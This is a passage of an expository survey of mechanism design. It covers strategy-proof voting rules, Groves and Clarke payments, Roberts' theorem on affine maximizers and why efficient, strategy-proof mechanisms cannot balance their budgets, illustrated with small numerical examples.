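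A strategy-proof rule f for picking one option can be used to build a group ranking that satisfies Arrow's conditions, even though those conditions do not mention lying. *Dictatorship theorems* (Zorin-Kranich, 2015) gives a construction for the case where f can pick any of the options. The option that f picks goes at the top of the group's ranking. Every voter then moves that option to the bottom of their ballot, f picks again to fill second place, and so on. Monotonicity ensures that the group's order of any two options depends only on how the voters order those two. By Arrow's theorem the ranking has a dictator, who must also be the dictator of f.

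*Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's in a form a computer can check, and discusses gaps in the published literature. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a library for the proof language Lean, includes checked proofs of both theorems, along with results on Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms.

*Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) gives a short new proof of Arrow's theorem. It calls a profile dictatorial if the group's ranking matches some voter's and no voter with a different ranking can change the group's ranking alone. If every profile is dictatorial, the same voter is the dictator in all of them. If some profile is not dictatorial, independence allows a series of ballot changes that don't affect the group's ranking. At the end, every voter ranks the group's last option above its first, which contradicts unanimity.

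Voters might also lie to influence a group ranking, a problem Arrow's theorem does not address. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) shows that with at least five options and an even number of voters, no strategy-proof ranking rule can both treat voters equally and rank one option above another whenever every voter does. The proof uses a computer search for two small cases and induction for the rest.

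### Choosing between two options

The proof requires at least three options. With only two, majority rule is strategy-proof, and every voter's report can affect the outcome.

Somebody still has to choose the two options. If the ballots determine which two reach a final vote, three or more options can usually win, and the theorem applies to the whole procedure. Fixing the pair in advance avoids this, but then the group cannot choose a third option even if everyone prefers it.

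### Options along a line

Voters sometimes have preferences with a known structure. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied options that lie along a line, such as amounts of spending. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point, the peak, and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. (A voter may still dislike a move to the left more than an equal move to the right.)

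Suppose five residents must decide how many trees to plant, and their peaks are 10, 20, 25, 60 and 90. If they plant the average of the reported numbers, honest reports lead to 41 trees, but the resident who wants 60 can get exactly 60 by reporting 155. If they plant the median, the middle number, honest reports lead to 25 trees. The resident who wants 60 cannot raise the median, because any report above 25 leaves it unchanged and any report below 25 lowers it. Residents who want fewer than 25 trees likewise cannot lower it, and the one whose peak is 25 already gets the best outcome. The median rule is therefore strategy-proof, although no resident is a dictator or a dummy.

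The table in the proof shows why the theorem does not apply. Each of a, b and c comes last of the three for one of the groups. On a line, one of the three lies between the other two, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, so at least one column of the table is impossible. Black also showed that with an odd number of voters, the median peak wins a majority vote against every other option. Dasgupta and Maskin prove a related result that holds on any domain where some voting rule satisfies a list of conditions, including strategy-proofness, equal treatment of voters and equal treatment of options. On such a domain, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies them all. Their version of strategy-proofness also prevents groups of voters from gaining by lying together.

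Hervé Moulin's *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980) identified the other possibilities among rules that use only the reported peaks. The designer combines the n reports with n − 1 fixed numbers and takes the median of them all. These are the only such rules that are strategy-proof, treat voters equally and never pick an option when another is better for everyone. For the five residents, four fixed numbers at 40 would lead to 40 trees unless all five peaks were above 40 or all five were below it. Four fixed numbers at 0 would always select the lowest peak.

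The median requires no payments, so the budget balances, but it may not be efficient. Suppose each tree above or below a resident's preferred number is a loss worth 10 in money to the resident who wants 90 trees and 1 to each of the other four. Each extra tree below 90 is then worth 10 to that resident, while the others lose at most 4 in total. The efficient number is therefore 90, but the median is still 25.

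Another structured domain, described by Nath in *Game Theory and Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, is the division of a task among workers who each have an ideal share. Suppose three workers' ideal shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 of the task. If shares are proportional to reports, the worker who wants 0.2 gets a third, but could get exactly 0.2 by reporting 0.1. Yves Sprumont's uniform rule of 1991 avoids this problem. When the ideal shares add up to less than the whole task, it gives each worker the larger of their ideal share and a common minimum. Here the minimum is a third, so each worker does a third of the task, and the worker who wants 0.2 cannot get less by reporting 0.1. The rule is strategy-proof and treats the workers equally, and no other division would be better for one worker without being worse for another.

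### Drawing lots

A rule can also use the ballots to set each option's probability of winning. Gibbard studied such rules in 1977 and called one strategy-proof if no false ranking could ever raise a voter's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with the true ranking. One example is to draw a ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Another is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Gibbard called both unattractive, but he proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a random draw among rules under which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two fixed options can win.

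If the group draws two options at random, everyone may prefer a third option to both. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below another, only random dictatorship remains. Under random dictatorship, the group draws a voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and adopts that voter's first choice. Gibbard credits this result to Hugo Sonnenschein.

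Under random dictatorship, no voter with a positive chance of being drawn is a dummy before the draw, but afterwards only one ballot matters. The rule also never selects a compromise that no voter ranks first. In Nath's four-voter profile, giving each ballot an equal chance selects d with probability one half and a and c with probability one quarter each, while b, everyone's second choice, has no chance. Suppose each voter values a first choice at 100, a second choice at 90 and the others at almost nothing. The draw is then worth about 50 to voters 2 and 4 and about 25 to voters 1 and 3, while b would be worth 90 to each. Gibbard proved that if a strategy-proof rule never selects a lottery when another would give every voter higher expected utility, one voter must be dictator with certainty.

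### Why payments change the problem

With money, an outcome consists of an option and a list of payments. Nath's lecture on monetary transfers notes that these outcomes violate the theorem's assumption about rankings. Every agent with quasi-linear utility would rather have option a and pay 5 than have option a and pay 10, so no profile contains the opposite ranking. Agents are also indifferent between outcomes that differ only in what other people pay, but the proof above uses strict rankings.

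The proof requires voters who could rank any outcome in the range first. An agent with quasi-linear utility never ranks a combination of an option and a payment first, because it would prefer the same option with a smaller payment. This restriction comes entirely from the money, since agents may still value the options in any way.

Even when agents have quasi-linear utility, a strategy-proof mechanism without payments must have a dictator if its range includes three or more options, because agents' valuations can produce any ranking of the options. Groves payments let a group choose efficiently without a dictator. But payments cannot make every choice rule strategy-proof. In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved a counterpart to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for mechanisms with money.

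## Which choice rules payments can support (1977–1979)

Groves and Clarke had found payments that make the efficient choice strategy-proof, but neither had shown that these were the only ones, so some other scheme might have left no surplus. No one had established whether payments could also serve other aims, such as giving some members more say or protecting whoever stands to lose most. Between 1977 and 1979, economists answered both questions for the case where agents can assign any values to the options.

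### Efficient choice requires Groves payments

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (1977) that if agents may have any valuations, only Groves payments make an efficient choice strategy-proof.

Suppose that, with the others' reports v₋ᵢ fixed, two of agent i's reports lead to the same option but different payments. If the report with the higher payment is the honest one, agent i gains by giving the other. In a truthful mechanism, agent i's report can therefore affect the payment only through the choice. In effect, each option a has a price qᵢ(a) for agent i that depends only on the others' reports.

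The second step works out the differences between these prices. Write S(a) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a) for the others' total value of a. In a contest between a and b, an efficient f picks a if

vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b) > S(b) − S(a),

while agent i would rather have a, at these prices, if

vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b) > qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(b).

If the right-hand sides differ, agent i could have a valuation for which vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b) lies between them and every other option is worth very little. The group would then choose one of the two options while agent i preferred the other, so agent i would gain by lying. The right-hand sides must therefore be equal, so qᵢ(a) + S(a) = qᵢ(b) + S(b). This holds for every pair of options, so the sum is the same for all of them. If we call this sum hᵢ(v₋ᵢ), the price of a is hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) − S(a), which is the Groves payment.

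For example, agent 2's neighbours value A at 40 and B at 20, so B must cost agent 2 exactly 20 more than A. If B cost 25 more, and agent 2 valued B at 22 and A at 0, the efficient choice would be B, by 42 to 40, but agent 2 would do better to report 0 for B and get A. If B cost only 15 more and agent 2 valued it at 18, the efficient choice would be A, by 40 to 38, but agent 2 would exaggerate its value for B to get it.

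### When valuations can change gradually

Groves payments do not generally sum to zero, so a designer who knows something about the agents' valuations might hope to use other payments. The proof above relies on valuations close to the point where two options tie. Suppose that agent 2's value for B can only be a multiple of 10, and that the group chooses A in a tie. The group then chooses B if agent 2's value for it is 30 or more, and A if it is 20 or less. Charging agent 2 any extra amount between 20 and 30 for B keeps honest reports optimal.

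Holmström showed in 1979 that most other restrictions make no difference. He proved that if a domain is "smoothly connected", only Groves payments work on it. Roughly, a domain is smoothly connected if any valuation in it can turn into any other along a path that stays in the domain, with the value of each option changing smoothly and at a limited rate. Every convex domain has this property, because it contains every weighted average of any two of its valuations, and these averages form a straight path between them. The sets of all continuous valuations, all concave valuations and all concave quadratic valuations are convex.

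His proof follows an agent along such a path. Let y be the agent's true position on it, and suppose that honesty is optimal both under a Groves payment and under a second rule that charges an extra g(m) for reporting position m. If y changes slightly, an honest agent's utility changes because the agent values the chosen option slightly differently and because the agent's report changes. The effect of the changed report is negligible, because the old report was already the best one and utility is flat near a maximum. The effect of the changed value is the same under both payment rules, because both accompany the same choice. The agent's utility therefore changes at the same rate under both, which is possible only if g is constant. The limit on the rate of change ensures that g cannot increase at isolated points where the rates are undefined. The extra charge is thus the same at both ends of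 the path, so it does not depend on the agent's report.

Holmström also gave an example in which the path has a kink and payments other than Groves payments work. The version here keeps its structure but uses simpler numbers. Two neighbours choose the height d of a wall, from 0 to 1 metre. Agent 2 gains 2 for each metre. Agent 1 does not mind a wall up to a height x, which only agent 1 knows, but loses 4 for each metre above it. The efficient height is x, since above it agent 1 loses more per metre than agent 2 gains. Under a Groves payment, agent 1 receives 2d, so overstating x gains 2 per metre but loses 4, while understating it loses 2. If agent 1 receives an extra 1 for each metre reported, overstating x still loses 1 per metre overall and understating it loses 3. Honesty therefore remains optimal, although the extra payment depends on agent 1's own report. The smooth argument fails because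 it needs utility to be flat at the honest report, and here utility has a sharp peak there.

If the set of options is finite, smoothness is unnecessary. Nisan proves that it is enough for each agent's domain to be connected, which means that it does not split into separate pieces with gaps between them. The result covers every social choice function, efficient or not. If payments p make f strategy-proof, then other payments p′ do so if and only if

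p′ᵢ(v) = pᵢ(v) + hᵢ(v₋ᵢ)

for some functions hᵢ. To see why, suppose that two almost identical valuations of agent i lead to different options, a and b. Neither type of agent may gain by imitating the other, which leaves almost no room for the difference between the two prices. In a connected domain, a chain of such pairs links all the options that agent i can bring about, and this settles every price difference. The result is a form of revenue equivalence, a name that comes from auctions. If two strategy-proof auctions always pick the same winner and charge the losers nothing, they earn the seller the same revenue.

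Revenue equivalence can extend a result about one payment rule to every payment rule that supports the same choice rule. The three farmers value an irrigation channel at 70, 20 and 10, and it costs 90. Suppose the mechanism may never leave a farmer worse off than having no channel and paying nothing. It then cannot charge a farmer who values the channel at 0, whether or not the group builds it. The difference between what each farmer pays with and without the channel is already fixed, so farmers 1, 2 and 3 pay at most 60, 10 and 0 for it. Farmer 2, for instance, pays at most 10 because the other two farmers' values total 80, which is 10 less than the cost. Together the farmers pay at most 70, leaving at least 20 of the cost uncovered. Nisan concludes more generally that no efficient and strategy-proof mechanism with voluntary participation can recover the cost of a public project.

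### Gaps between possible valuations

Real domains sometimes have gaps. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) mentions an auctioneer who knows that a developer will bid at least $10 million for rights in San Francisco or in New York, but not in both, and an American spectrum auction in which bidders had to click on preset amounts. The paper examines how much a seller can charge in such cases while keeping the choice efficient, honest reports optimal and participation voluntary.

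They found that on domains with gaps, hᵢ can sometimes depend on which option the group chooses as well as on what the others report. In one example, two items, A and B, are for sale. Bidder 1 offers 5 for A, bidder 2 offers 3 for B, and bidder 3 offers 1 for A. The auctioneer knows that bidder 1 wants exactly one of the items and values it at 4 or more, but does not know which one. The efficient choice gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2.

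Under the Clarke mechanism, bidder 1 pays 4 − 3 = 1, because the others could get 4 without her and get 3 with her. The seller can earn more with a Groves payment that replaces the 4 with the lowest total value, including her own, that could have resulted from any valuation she might have had. That total is 5, which would have resulted if she had wanted only B and valued it at 4, so she pays 5 − 3 = 2. On a connected domain, no strategy-proof and efficient mechanism with voluntary participation could charge more.

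Here, the auctioneer can charge her 4 for whichever item she wins. She always wins the item she wants, no report lowers the price, and the item is worth at least 4 to her. In the Groves formula, h₁ would have to be 7 if she wins A and 5 if she wins B, so this is not a Groves payment.

The freedom to set such prices shrinks as the domain grows. Suppose bidder 1 might value A at 4 and B at 5. The efficient choice would give her A, since 4 + 3 exceeds 5 + 1. If both items cost 4, she would gain 1 by pretending to want only B. So A must cost at least 1 less than B, which means at most 3 if B costs 4.

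Prasad and colleagues also extended the theorem on Groves payments. Suppose all the bids for an object will be close to some high number if its quality is good and close to some low number if it is poor. The set of possible profiles then has a gap, but there is no gap in each bidder's possible valuations given the others' reports. Groves payments are still the only ones that work, because the argument about prices holds the others' reports fixed.

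### How a choice must respond to a changed report

A group may not want to maximise total value. The prices from the first step of Green and Laffont's proof exist in any strategy-proof mechanism, and they limit what f can be. Suppose that f picks a when agent i reports vᵢ and b when agent i reports v′ᵢ, with the others' reports fixed. An agent with the first valuation must not gain by reporting the second, and the reverse must also hold, so

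vᵢ(b) − vᵢ(a) ≤ qᵢ(b) − qᵢ(a) ≤ v′ᵢ(b) − v′ᵢ(a).

The prices cancel when we compare the two ends of the chain of inequalities. If an agent's changed report moves the choice from a to b, the agent cannot have lowered its value for b relative to a. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006) call this condition weak monotonicity in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*.

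It rules out some appealing aims. Suppose a group wants to choose the option whose lowest valuation is as high as possible, in order to protect its worst-off member. There are two agents, and agent 1 may have either of two valuations:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent 1, first valuation | 5 | 10 |
| Agent 1, second valuation | 3 | 7 |

With the first valuation, the lowest value is 5 for a and 4 for b, so the group picks a. With the second, the lowest value is 3 for a and 4 for b, so the group picks b, even though the extra value agent 1 places on b over a has fallen from 5 to 4. No payments can keep agent 1 honest in both cases, because b would have to cost at least 5 more than a in the first case and at most 4 more in the second.

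On a small domain, weak monotonicity does not guarantee that payments can support a rule, because it compares valuations only in pairs. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an agent three possible valuations of the options a, b and c: (0, 55, 70), (0, 60, 85) and (0, 40, 75). The rule picks a for the first, b for the second and c for the third, and every pair satisfies weak monotonicity. Let the price of a be 0. The price of b must then be at least 55, or an agent with the first valuation would report the second. The price of c must be at least 25 more than the price of b, or an agent with the second valuation would report the third. An agent with the third valuation would therefore pay at least 80 for c, which is worth 75 to them, and would do better to report the first.

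On larger domains, such cycles cannot arise if the rule is weakly monotone. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that suitable payments then exist on several kinds of domain, including one where the agent may have any non-negative valuation in which adding goods to a bundle never lowers its value. Nisan reports that the same is true on every convex domain. But weak monotonicity is a condition on one agent at a time, so it does not directly describe the rules that satisfy it for every agent.

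### Roberts' theorem

Kevin Roberts supplied that description in *The Characterization of Implementable Choice Rules* (1979), for agents who may have any valuations. His theorem is as follows:

If there are at least three options, f can pick any of them, and some payments make f strategy-proof, then there are weights wᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, and a constant c(a) for each option such that f always picks an option that maximises

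Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(a) + c(a).

Such a rule is an affine maximizer. The weights make some agents' valuations count more than others', and the constants are fixed bonuses or handicaps for the options. The rule makes the efficient choice when the weights are equal and there are no bonuses or handicaps. A project's cost can be a handicap, as when the farmers build their channel only if its total value exceeds its cost of 90.

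The payments that support an affine maximizer are a weighted form of Groves's. An agent with a positive weight pays

pᵢ(v) = hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) − (1/wᵢ)[Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼvⱼ(f(v)) + c(f(v))].

Honesty is still optimal because agent i's utility is now 1/wᵢ times the weighted total, including the bonus, minus hᵢ(v₋ᵢ). By revenue equivalence, no other payments support the rule.

Suppose the three neighbours give agent 1 a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1 each. They also add option C, leaving the land as it is, which is worth 0 to each of them.

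| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (weight 2) | 2 × 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 (weight 1) | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Agent 3 (weight 1) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 80 | 50 | 0 |

The group now chooses A, although B has the greater unweighted total. Let each hᵢ be the best weighted total without agent i, divided by wᵢ, as in the Clarke mechanism. Without agent 1, the others would choose B and have a total of 50. With A they have nothing, so agent 1 pays 50/2 = 25 and keeps 15. This price is also the threshold for agent 1 to be decisive, since A beats B whenever it is worth more than 25 to agent 1. The group would still choose A if either agent 2 or agent 3 were absent, so neither of them pays. If the neighbours give C a bonus of 60 to discourage change, A still wins, but the best total without agent 1 rises to 60, so agent 1 pays 60/2 = 30.

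If agent 1's weight were zero, B would win however much A was worth to agent 1. An agent with zero weight is a dummy, except that its report may break ties between options with the same weighted total. A dummy may still pay or receive money, but the amount can depend only on the others' reports. Decades later, theorists used Roberts' theorem to prove that some mechanisms with a balanced budget must include such an agent.

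At the other extreme, one agent has all the weight. Without bonuses, that agent is a dictator like the one in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and no payments are necessary. With bonuses, the agent still decides alone but has to pay more for options with smaller bonuses. Payments thus allow all the rules between dictatorship and equal weights, but no rules of any other form.

### Where the weights come from

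Dobzinski and Nisan's *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem* calls Roberts' own proof somewhat "magical" and offers one built from separate parts. Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan's *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem* gives two more, one of which keeps Roberts' central idea but simplifies the construction. The proof in Mishra and Sen's *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) is the easiest to picture, and its main steps are as follows.

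Weak monotonicity implies that if f picks a, and every agent's value for a then rises relative to every other option, f must still pick a. Roberts called this property positive association of differences. The proof changes the reports one agent at a time. If the choice moved from a to b at some step, the agent whose report had just changed would have lowered b relative to a, which violates weak monotonicity.

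Now assume that f is neutral, meaning it treats all options alike. Then f distinguishes options only by their columns of valuations, (v₁(a), …, vₙ(a)). Mishra and Sen use positive association to show that whether one column beats another does not depend on the other columns. If there are three options, any three columns x, y and z can appear in the same profile. So if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z, and f in effect ranks all possible columns.

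This ranking puts one column above another if every agent's value is higher in the first. Adding the same amounts to both columns doesn't change their order, because only differences between options affect the choice. Suppose there are two agents and the column (0, 0) ties with (1, −2). Adding (1, −2) to both shows that (1, −2) ties with (2, −4), and so on. The midpoint (½, −1) must also tie with (0, 0). If it ranked above (0, 0), adding (½, −1) to both would put (1, −2) above (½, −1) and therefore above (0, 0), which contradicts the tie. By the same argument, it can't rank below (0, 0).

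Repeated halving fills in the rest of the line, since the ranking has no sudden jumps. All the columns that tie with (0, 0) lie on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 0. Adding the same amounts to every column on this line gives a parallel line of ties, so every line of ties has the same slope. A gain of 1 for agent 1 therefore always offsets a loss of 2 for agent 2, and f maximises 2v₁(a) + v₂(a). With more agents, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and their slopes again give the weights.

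If f is not neutral, Mishra and Sen first measure how much it favours each option. They start with every valuation at zero and find the amount that every agent would have to add to a losing option for it to tie with the winner. Applying f after adding each option's amount to every agent's valuation of it gives a neutral rule, which must maximise a weighted sum. The constant c(a) is minus the amount for option a times the sum of the weights, so it is lower for an option that needs a larger addition to tie.

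### Two options and narrower domains

The theorem is false with only two options, because the step from x to y to z needs three. Majority rule is strategy-proof without payments, but it ignores how much the options are worth, so it is not an affine maximizer. Some rules that do respond to the size of the valuations are not affine maximizers either. Suppose the neighbours choose between A and B by adding up the squares of their supporters' valuations. A then wins by 1,600 to 900 + 400 = 1,300. If agent 1 pays √1,300, or about 36, they have no reason to lie, because that is the lowest valuation at which A would have won. Marchant and Mishra, in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives*, look for extra conditions that would leave only affine maximizers with two options.

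The same device works with more options if a single number describes each agent. In many auctions, for example, a bidder has one value for winning and values every other outcome at zero. Nisan shows that in this setting a choice rule is strategy-proof with suitable payments whenever a higher report can never turn a winner into a loser. If losers pay nothing, a winner must pay the lowest report that would still have won. Payments can even support maximizing the lowest valuation here, which they cannot do when agents may have any valuations.

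Upper and lower limits on valuations can also create exceptions to the theorem. Mishra and Sen describe a rule by Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu for two agents whose valuations of a, b and c all lie between 0 and 1. In effect, the rule picks the option with the highest total after deducting 1.5 from a's, except that c wins whenever agent 1 values it at least 0.5 more than b. Suppose agent 1 values b at 0.1 and c at 0.7, while agent 2 values them at 0.9 and 0.1. Then c wins, although b's total is 1.0 and c's is only 0.8. The rule is strategy-proof with suitable payments, but it is not an affine maximizer. This is possible because a's total after the deduction is always below 0.5, too low to win when agent 1's preference for c decides the outcome, so the special condition involves only b and c. Without limits on the valuations, a's total could be high enough to win in those cases.

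That rule treats the options differently. Mishra and Sen proved that if each agent's valuations can lie anywhere in an open interval that is the same for every option, a neutral rule, meaning one that treats the options alike, can be strategy-proof only if it maximises a weighted sum of the valuations. If the rule also treats the agents alike, the weights are equal, so the choice is efficient and the payments must be Groves payments. The result does not cover auctions of several objects, because a bidder is usually indifferent between outcomes that give him the same objects. Other neutral rules are possible in those auctions.

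### When money changes what an option is worth

All of these theorems assume quasi-linear utility. In an appendix to their 1977 article, Green and Laffont dropped the assumption that utility is separable in money and found that no strategy-proof mechanism can then guarantee an efficient choice. Groves payments fail, for example, if agent 2 would normally give up 30 to have B instead of A, but only 15 after paying a large fee. With quasi-linear utility, a fee that depends only on the others' reports would not affect agent 2's best report, but here it changes how much B is worth to agent 2. Because agent 2 does not know the fee when reporting, no single number is always the best report.

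Part of Roberts' theorem still holds when utilities are not quasi-linear. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) replaces valuations with willingness to pay, the most an agent would pay for an option rather than get the worst option for free. It proves that a rule on certain large domains with at least three options must again be an affine maximizer, but of willingness to pay. The proof also assumes that participation is voluntary and that the mechanism never pays agents.

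## Why the payments cannot sum to zero (1975–1990)

The Clarke mechanism leaves the three neighbours with a surplus of 30, and the three farmers pay 120 for a channel that costs 90. Each hᵢ can be any function of the other agents' reports, and different choices would change these amounts. In the mid-1970s several economists proved that no choice balances the budget at every profile. When there are at least two agents and two options, and agents may have any valuations, no mechanism can be all three of strategy-proof, efficient and budget balanced.

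Narahari calls this the Green–Laffont impossibility theorem. *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem* (Green, Kohlberg and Laffont, 1976) reports it for a yes-or-no project that each person may value at any positive or negative amount, and refers to a proof that Green and Laffont wrote the same year. Leonid Hurwicz had presented a proof at a congress in Toronto in 1975, and Mark Walker circulated another in 1976. *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Laffont and Maskin, 1980) cites all three proofs and studies narrower domains, in which a single number describes each agent. The proof below uses an identity that *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2018) credits to Walker.

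### Adding up the payments

On a domain this rich, only Groves payments make an efficient choice strategy-proof. Their total is

Σᵢ pᵢ(v) = Σᵢ hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) − (n − 1)W(v).

Budget balance therefore requires

(n − 1)W(v) = Σᵢ hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) for every v.

Each term on the right is independent of one agent's report. The budget can balance only if W, which generally depends on all n reports, can be written as a sum of terms that each depend on at most n − 1 of them.

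To test this, we pick two possible reports for each agent, a first and a second, which gives 2ⁿ profiles. We add W at the profiles where an even number of agents give their second report, and subtract it where an odd number do. We then take the same alternating sum of h₁. The profiles form pairs that differ only in agent 1's report. Both profiles in a pair have the same h₁, which is added at one and subtracted at the other, so it cancels. The same happens with every other hᵢ. If the budget balances, the alternating sum of W must therefore be zero, whichever two reports we pick for each agent.

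Suppose two neighbours decide whether to build a fence. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both, and the fence is worth either 1 or −1 to each.

| Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | W | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | + |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | − |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | − |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | + |

The alternating sum is 2, so no functions h₁ and h₂ balance the budget at all four profiles.

With three neighbours, the values 1 and −1 are not enough to prove that the payments cannot sum to zero. W is 3 when all three want the fence, 1 at each of the three profiles where exactly one objects, and 0 otherwise, so the alternating sum is 3 − 3 = 0. But if each neighbour values the fence at either 1 or −2, a single objection brings the total down to zero. W is then 3 when all three want the fence and 0 at the other seven profiles, so the alternating sum is 3. For n agents, the values 1 and −(n − 1) give an alternating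 sum of n.

The valuations between these extremes matter too, because they make Groves payments the only possible ones. If 1 and −1 were the only possible values, the neighbours could adopt the rule of building the fence only when both want it, without any payments. That rule is strategy-proof, and it is efficient because the total is zero when they disagree. If the fence may be worth any amount between −1 and 1, the domain is convex, so Holmström's uniqueness theorem applies and balance is impossible. The same is true for any interval around zero, however short, since we can scale the example down to fit.

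The same calculation gives a lower bound on the surplus. The alternating sum of the surpluses must equal −(n − 1) times the alternating sum of W, and for two neighbours this product is −2. If the mechanism never runs a deficit, the surpluses at the two profiles where the neighbours disagree must therefore add up to at least 2, so one of them is at least 1. Under the Clarke mechanism, the neighbour who prevents the fence pays 1 when they disagree, and nobody pays when they agree. Its largest surplus at these four profiles is therefore 1, the smallest possible for a Groves mechanism that avoids deficits.

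### Domains on which the budget can balance

If the alternating sum is zero for every choice of two reports per agent, balance is possible. To construct the payments, we fix a reference report for each agent and use it with the agent's actual report as the two reports in the alternating sum. Since the sum is zero, W(v) equals a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus W at a profile where reference reports replace the actual reports of one or more agents. Each term does not depend on the actual reports of those agents, so we can multiply it by n − 1 and include it in hᵢ for one of them.

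Laffont and Maskin credit Groves and Loeb with the best-known example. Suppose a group chooses an amount x of some shared good, and agent i's valuation is

vᵢ(x) = θᵢx − x²/2,

where only agent i knows θᵢ. This valuation is highest at x = θᵢ, so θᵢ is the amount the agent would like best. The efficient amount is the average of all the θᵢ, and substituting it gives

W = (Σᵢ θᵢ)²/(2n).

Multiplying out the square produces terms such as θ₁² and θ₁θ₂, each involving at most two agents. With three or more agents, every term therefore omits at least one agent, so the alternating sum is always zero. When there are only two agents, however, the term θ₁θ₂ involves both, so the payments cannot balance.

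For three agents, the functions

hᵢ = (θⱼ² + θₖ²)/6 + 2θⱼθₖ/3

balance the budget, where j and k are the other two agents. If three residents are choosing the size of a park and would like 3, 6 and 9 hectares, the efficient size is 6 hectares:

| | Preferred size | Value of 6 hectares | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Resident 2 | 6 | 18 | −3 |
| Resident 3 | 9 | 36 | 1.5 |

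The two residents with extreme preferences pay resident 2, and no money leaves the group. When the residents chose the number of trees by averaging their reports, they could gain by exaggerating. These payments remove that incentive. However, resident 1 ends up with −1.5 and would have preferred no park, so not everybody is willing to take part.

Groves and Loeb's broader model of firms that share an input does not have this property in general, as d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet noted. Laffont and Maskin found the exact condition for smooth problems in which one number θᵢ describes each agent's valuation. In terms of W, their condition is that

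∂ⁿW/∂θ₁∂θ₂…∂θₙ = 0

at every profile. This is the alternating-sum test for very small changes in the reports, and it can show whether balance is possible before anybody tries to construct the payments.

Their condition rules out a balanced budget for two agents whenever each agent can always shift the chosen amount by slightly changing their report. A balanced budget would require W to be a function of θ₁ plus a function of θ₂, so the effect of θ₁ on W could not depend on θ₂. But a small change in θ₁ changes W by changing what the chosen amount is worth to agent 1, and the size of that change depends on the amount, which agent 2 can shift.

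With more agents, whether the budget can balance may depend on small differences between domains. Laffont and Maskin consider the valuations x − θᵢx², which are also quadratic in x, but here the private number θᵢ multiplies x². W is then n²/(4Σᵢθᵢ), which cannot be written as a sum of terms that each omit at least one agent's θᵢ. For three agents whose θᵢ may be 1 or 2, the alternating sum is only 0.0375. Because this is not zero, the budget cannot balance exactly, although the test does not rule out a very small imbalance.

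They found that balance also fails for several other families, including θᵢ log x − x and θᵢx − x³/3, and conjectured that the quadratic family of Groves and Loeb is the only nontrivial exception. The conjecture is too strong if there are four or more agents. For the valuations θᵢx − (2/3)x^(3/2), with every θᵢ positive, the efficient amount is the square of the average θᵢ, and W = (Σᵢθᵢ)³/(3n²). Each term of the expanded cube involves at most three agents' θᵢ, so with four or more agents every term again omits at least one.

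The payments can also sum to zero in some trivial cases. If everyone is known to like the same amount best, the group can choose that amount and charge nobody. If one agent's preferences are known, W does not depend on any report from that agent, so the others can balance the budget by paying their surplus to that agent.

Laffont and Maskin also linked balance to collusion. If an efficient, strategy-proof mechanism leaves a surplus that varies with the reports, the whole group may be able to gain by agreeing on false reports that reduce it. They showed that an efficient, strategy-proof mechanism prevents this only if its payments always sum to the same amount, which the designer can set to zero. Smaller coalitions are harder to guard against. If each agent can always shift the chosen amount, no efficient, strategy-proof mechanism can stop one particular pair of agents who share their gains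 from profiting by lying.

### How often efficiency fails

An impossibility theorem of this kind can hold even if the budget is unbalanced at only one profile. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions*, proved the stronger result that, for a broad class of problems with quasi-linear utility, the outcomes of any strategy-proof mechanism are not Pareto optimal "virtually everywhere". An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other feasible outcome is better for somebody and worse for nobody. With quasi-linear utility, this requires an efficient choice and no wasted money.

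For example, if two agents have the valuations θᵢx − x²/2, they pay (θ₁ − θ₂)²/4 in total under the Clarke mechanism, so the surplus is zero only if they want exactly the same amount. If they do, an arbitrarily small change in either agent's preferences creates a surplus. If there is already a surplus, a small enough change cannot remove it. In mathematical terms, the set of preference profiles with a surplus is open and dense.

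Hurwicz and Walker (1990) extended the result to more kinds of economy in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*. They showed that any continuous strategy-proof mechanism produces outcomes that are not Pareto optimal on an open and dense set of profiles. Their theorem covers exchange economies with any number of people and goods, as well as economies with public goods and other externalities. It also applies to indirect mechanisms in which everyone has a dominant strategy.

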